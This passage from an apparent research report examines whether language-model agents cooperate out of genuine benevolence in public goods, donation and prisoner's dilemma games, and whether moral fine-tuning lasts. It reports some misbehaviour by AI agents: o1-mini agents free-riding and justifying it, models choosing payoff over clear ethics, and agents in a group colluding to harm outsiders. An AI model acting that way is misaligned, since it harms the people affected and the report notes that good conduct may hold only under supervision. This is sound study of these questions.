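| o3-mini, medium effort | reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

Every non-reasoning model contributed more than every reasoning model. The o1-mini agents usually chose the community without sanctions, and one justified contributing nothing there on the grounds that no mechanism enforced cooperation. People in the same position mostly moved to the community with sanctions.

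The three o3-mini rows don't fit the paper's title well, because that model contributed more on average when it put more effort into reasoning. However, the high-effort figure and the o1-preview figure each come from a single run. The two groups of models also differ in many ways besides reasoning, including how their developers trained them. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, also found that reasoning models cooperate less and are less willing to punish free riders, so the pattern isn't limited to one experiment. It may still be limited to that generation of models, and it is an open question whether the leading models of late 2026 free-ride in the same way.

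High contributions aren't necessarily benevolent either. In one round, a Llama agent explained that giving all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". Counting only returns from the project, that is a mistake, because the agent gets back less than a quarter of each token it gives. The agent also hoped that its generosity would influence how others rewarded and punished it. If it corrected the mistake and expected no reward, none of its stated reasons for contributing would remain. Burton-Chellew and West suspected that human players were similarly confused.

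Fear of punishment explains little of the Llama agents' cooperation. They gave out about 6 punishments for every 100 rewards, whereas Gürerk's participants punished more often than they rewarded. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, and when people could reward but not punish, their contributions declined, while the Llama agents' contributions stayed high. The agents may have valued the group's success, or they may have repeated a cooperative pattern from their training without checking whether it benefited anyone, and the contributions alone are consistent with both explanations.

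### Giving across generations

In both these experiments, the population stays the same whatever the agents earn. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) adds selection. Each agent starts with 10 units and meets random partners, taking turns as donor and recipient. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up, so a donor whose only motive is benevolence needs a *w* above 1/2 to give. At the end of a game, the better-scoring half of the agents survive into the next generation, and newcomers see strategies from the previous generation before writing their own.

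Selection of this kind works against unconditional kindness, as it does in the donation game. But donors see information about the recipient's past behaviour, so generosity can last if strategies favour recipients who have been generous themselves, though the donors are then imposing an external sanction.

Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much richer over the generations than societies of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. A model's earlier training therefore affects whether a group develops norms of giving. But the prompt instructed every agent to finish with as many units as it could, so the experiment tested whether norms can make generosity profitable, not whether agents would give when it wasn't.

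### Training a model to be moral

Researchers can also change a model's dispositions directly by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b, a small Google model, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were those of the donation game with 1 added to every outcome, so defecting still raised a player's own payoff by 1 and lowered its partner's by 3.

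The researchers gave different copies of the model different rewards. Some learned from the game's payoffs alone. Others lost points for defecting against a partner who had cooperated, and others received the sum of both players' payoffs, which corresponds to *w* = 1.

Only the summed payoff is benevolent in this report's sense. The penalty trains an agent to follow a rule about how to treat cooperators, which it could do without caring what happens to them. The difference matters most when the partner defects. An agent rewarded with the sum still adds 2 to the total by helping a defector, so it has reason to keep helping, and a selfish partner can exploit it. An agent with only the penalty loses nothing by defecting in return. The penalty may therefore be safer than the summed payoff for a designer who wants lasting cooperation among strangers.

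Tennant and colleagues also trained some agents on the selfish reward and then on a moral one. These agents partly unlearned their selfish play. Some of the moral strategies carried over when the agents played four other two-player games.

The researchers gave the two actions neutral names to keep the model from recalling what it had read about prisoner's dilemmas. But when they swapped the names, the agents' behaviour changed. So the agents had partly learned to prefer one name over the other, and some of the apparent transfer to other games might come from this preference.

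Fine-tuning can also use examples of the desired behavior. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training GPT-4o to behave as either a purely selfish agent or *homo moralis*. The researchers calculated what each kind of agent would do in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves after the other, then trained the model on those answers. This teaches the model what a moral agent would choose, but only its behavior in situations the examples didn't cover could show whether it has anything like a moral agent's reasons.

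### Whether the training lasts

Tennant and colleagues' selfish agents became more moral, but none of the experiments put moral training before a selfish reward, which is the order the retention test requires. With a *w* of 1, the simple learner described earlier would take twice as long to lose the habit of cooperating as it took to acquire it. A language model can change in far more ways than that learner, which adjusts a single number, so this is at best a guess that a language model would also lose the habit more slowly than it acquired it.

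Experiments from 2026 test parts of the question. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained three larger models on the game's payoffs, with or without an added moral reward, and then tested them on 30 stories about topics such as deception and loyalty. Each story offers four choices, which Singh had graded for harm, selfishness and similar faults, so lower scores are better.

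| Model | Before training | Selfish reward | Reward for moral actions | Reward for moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 27 billion parameters | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion parameters | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.065 | 0.072 |

The selfish reward left the largest model about as ethical as before, made the middle one less ethical and, if anything, improved the smallest. This is weak evidence that larger models' values are more resistant to training, because the differences are small and come from only 30 stories. The middle model also got worse under both moral rewards, so training of any kind may have had that effect on it.

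The selfish reward may also have given Singh's models little reason to defect, because they played against tit for tat. In the donation game, a player who always defects against tit for tat gets 3 in the first round and nothing after that, while one who always cooperates gets 2 every round. To the extent that the training took account of later rounds, the selfish reward favored cooperation. Singh mainly studied prompts that press a model into an unethical role, and found that moral training made the largest model more resistant to them but not immune.

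*Social Priors* (2026) comes closer to testing retention. It trained copies of Qwen3-32B to be prosocial or antisocial, then gave every version, including the original, 100 steps of reinforcement learning on software tool use. Groups of five agents then shared a fishery. Prosocial groups kept the fishery going for 9.3 months on average, substantially longer than antisocial groups, and reached the twelfth month in 6 of 15 runs. So the difference in disposition outlasted some training on an unrelated task.

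That is encouraging but limited, because using tools correctly doesn't conflict with caring about others. An agent could learn the task perfectly without any pressure to change its *w*. A harder test would reward the model for taking more fish.

In the same experiment, the researchers replaced one of five ordinary agents in a stable group with a prosocial one, and 14 of 15 groups reached the twelfth month. If the settings were otherwise the same, a fishery did better with one prosocial agent among four ordinary ones than with five prosocial agents. The ordinary agents were evidently good at conserving fish already, and the prosocial agents' extra training may have made them more agreeable without making them better at managing a fishery.

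*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes the experiment needed for the retention test. Researchers would train an open model on people's responses to its conduct until it has a settled disposition, then train it in an environment that weakens that disposition and count the examples needed to reverse it.

The paper also makes a prediction for an idealised learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule. If *n* examples formed the disposition, about *n* contrary ones will reverse it. However, the chance of a lapse at the next decision after *k* contrary examples is roughly *k*/*n*, and these small chances add up, so the median time to the first lapse is only about √(2*n* log 2). With 10,000 formative examples, it takes about 10,000 contrary ones to undo the disposition, but there is an even chance of a lapse within the first 118, when the learner would still be behaving well about 99%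 of the time. In the donation game such a learner would count as cooperative for a long while, but a single lapse might be enough to keep a purse or empty a lake.

A learner that initially gave some probability to a rule having no exceptions would behave differently, because its lapses would become steadily rarer as it saw the rule hold. The proposed experiment would test which pattern a real model follows.

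### Familiar games and borrowed words

One objection to all this evidence is that these games already appear in language models' training data. A model asked to play a prisoner's dilemma may reproduce what people usually write about the game, so its choice may reflect those texts as much as its own dispositions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues partly answer this objection by changing the payoffs and retelling the game as a story. Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected, so the two models were not simply repeating the same learned answer. However, a story with the same structure is still fairly easy to recognise, and Tennant and colleagues' trouble with labels shows that disguising a game can introduce new problems.

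Prompts cause more difficulty than memory. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reviews evidence that models often give different verdicts on the same moral dilemma when asked again or when only the wording changes. If an agent's *w* also depends on phrasing, it isn't the stable quantity that the calculations in this report assume. Comparisons may still be informative if everything else stays the same. In GovSim, for example, adding a greedy newcomer made outcomes worse, whatever the wording contributed to the agents' restraint.

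Other work treats this sensitivity to prompts as useful. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the weight people give to others' welfare. People who give it more weight cooperate more in the centipede game, where two players take turns deciding how to split a growing sum. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that describing such an orientation in the prompt makes a model play more like people do. A researcher can therefore set something like *w* in words. But whoever writes the next prompt can change it, so a motive set this way still needs someone to protect the instructions, just as an agreement needs someone to enforce it.

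The strongest objection is that agents can use cooperative language without having cooperative motives, and some experiments support it. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models played the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game in stories that made the moral choice clear, but they often didn't choose it, especially when it would lower their payoff. *MicroVerse* (2026) describes a long simulation in which agents write rules for themselves. In one run, the researchers merged paraphrased rules, read the rest, and found that a group with ruthless characters had a net gain of only one rule that protected others. The raw count, a net gain of nine rules, would have suggested more moral growth.

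Economists can't see human motives either, so they infer them from what people do when kindness lowers their earnings and nobody can repay them. That seems a fair standard for language-model agents too, but few of the experiments here meet it. GovSim rewards foresight, the donor game has reputations, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' most cooperative agents expected to gain by contributing. A cleaner test would be an anonymous donation game played once with each of many partners, with unfamiliar stories and nothing in the prompt about what the agent should want.

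### Agents at work

Evidence from groups of agents doing real work is scarce, and more of it would still be hard to interpret. A company that deploys agents can read their messages, correct them and shut them down, much like Hobbes's sovereign. Agents' good behaviour under such supervision is therefore weak evidence of good motives.

Agents may also treat each other well but harm outsiders, as they would if they collaborated on an attack on an outside company. An experiment that scores only how group members treat each other would count that as a success, but Cumberland's benevolence was owed to all rational beings.
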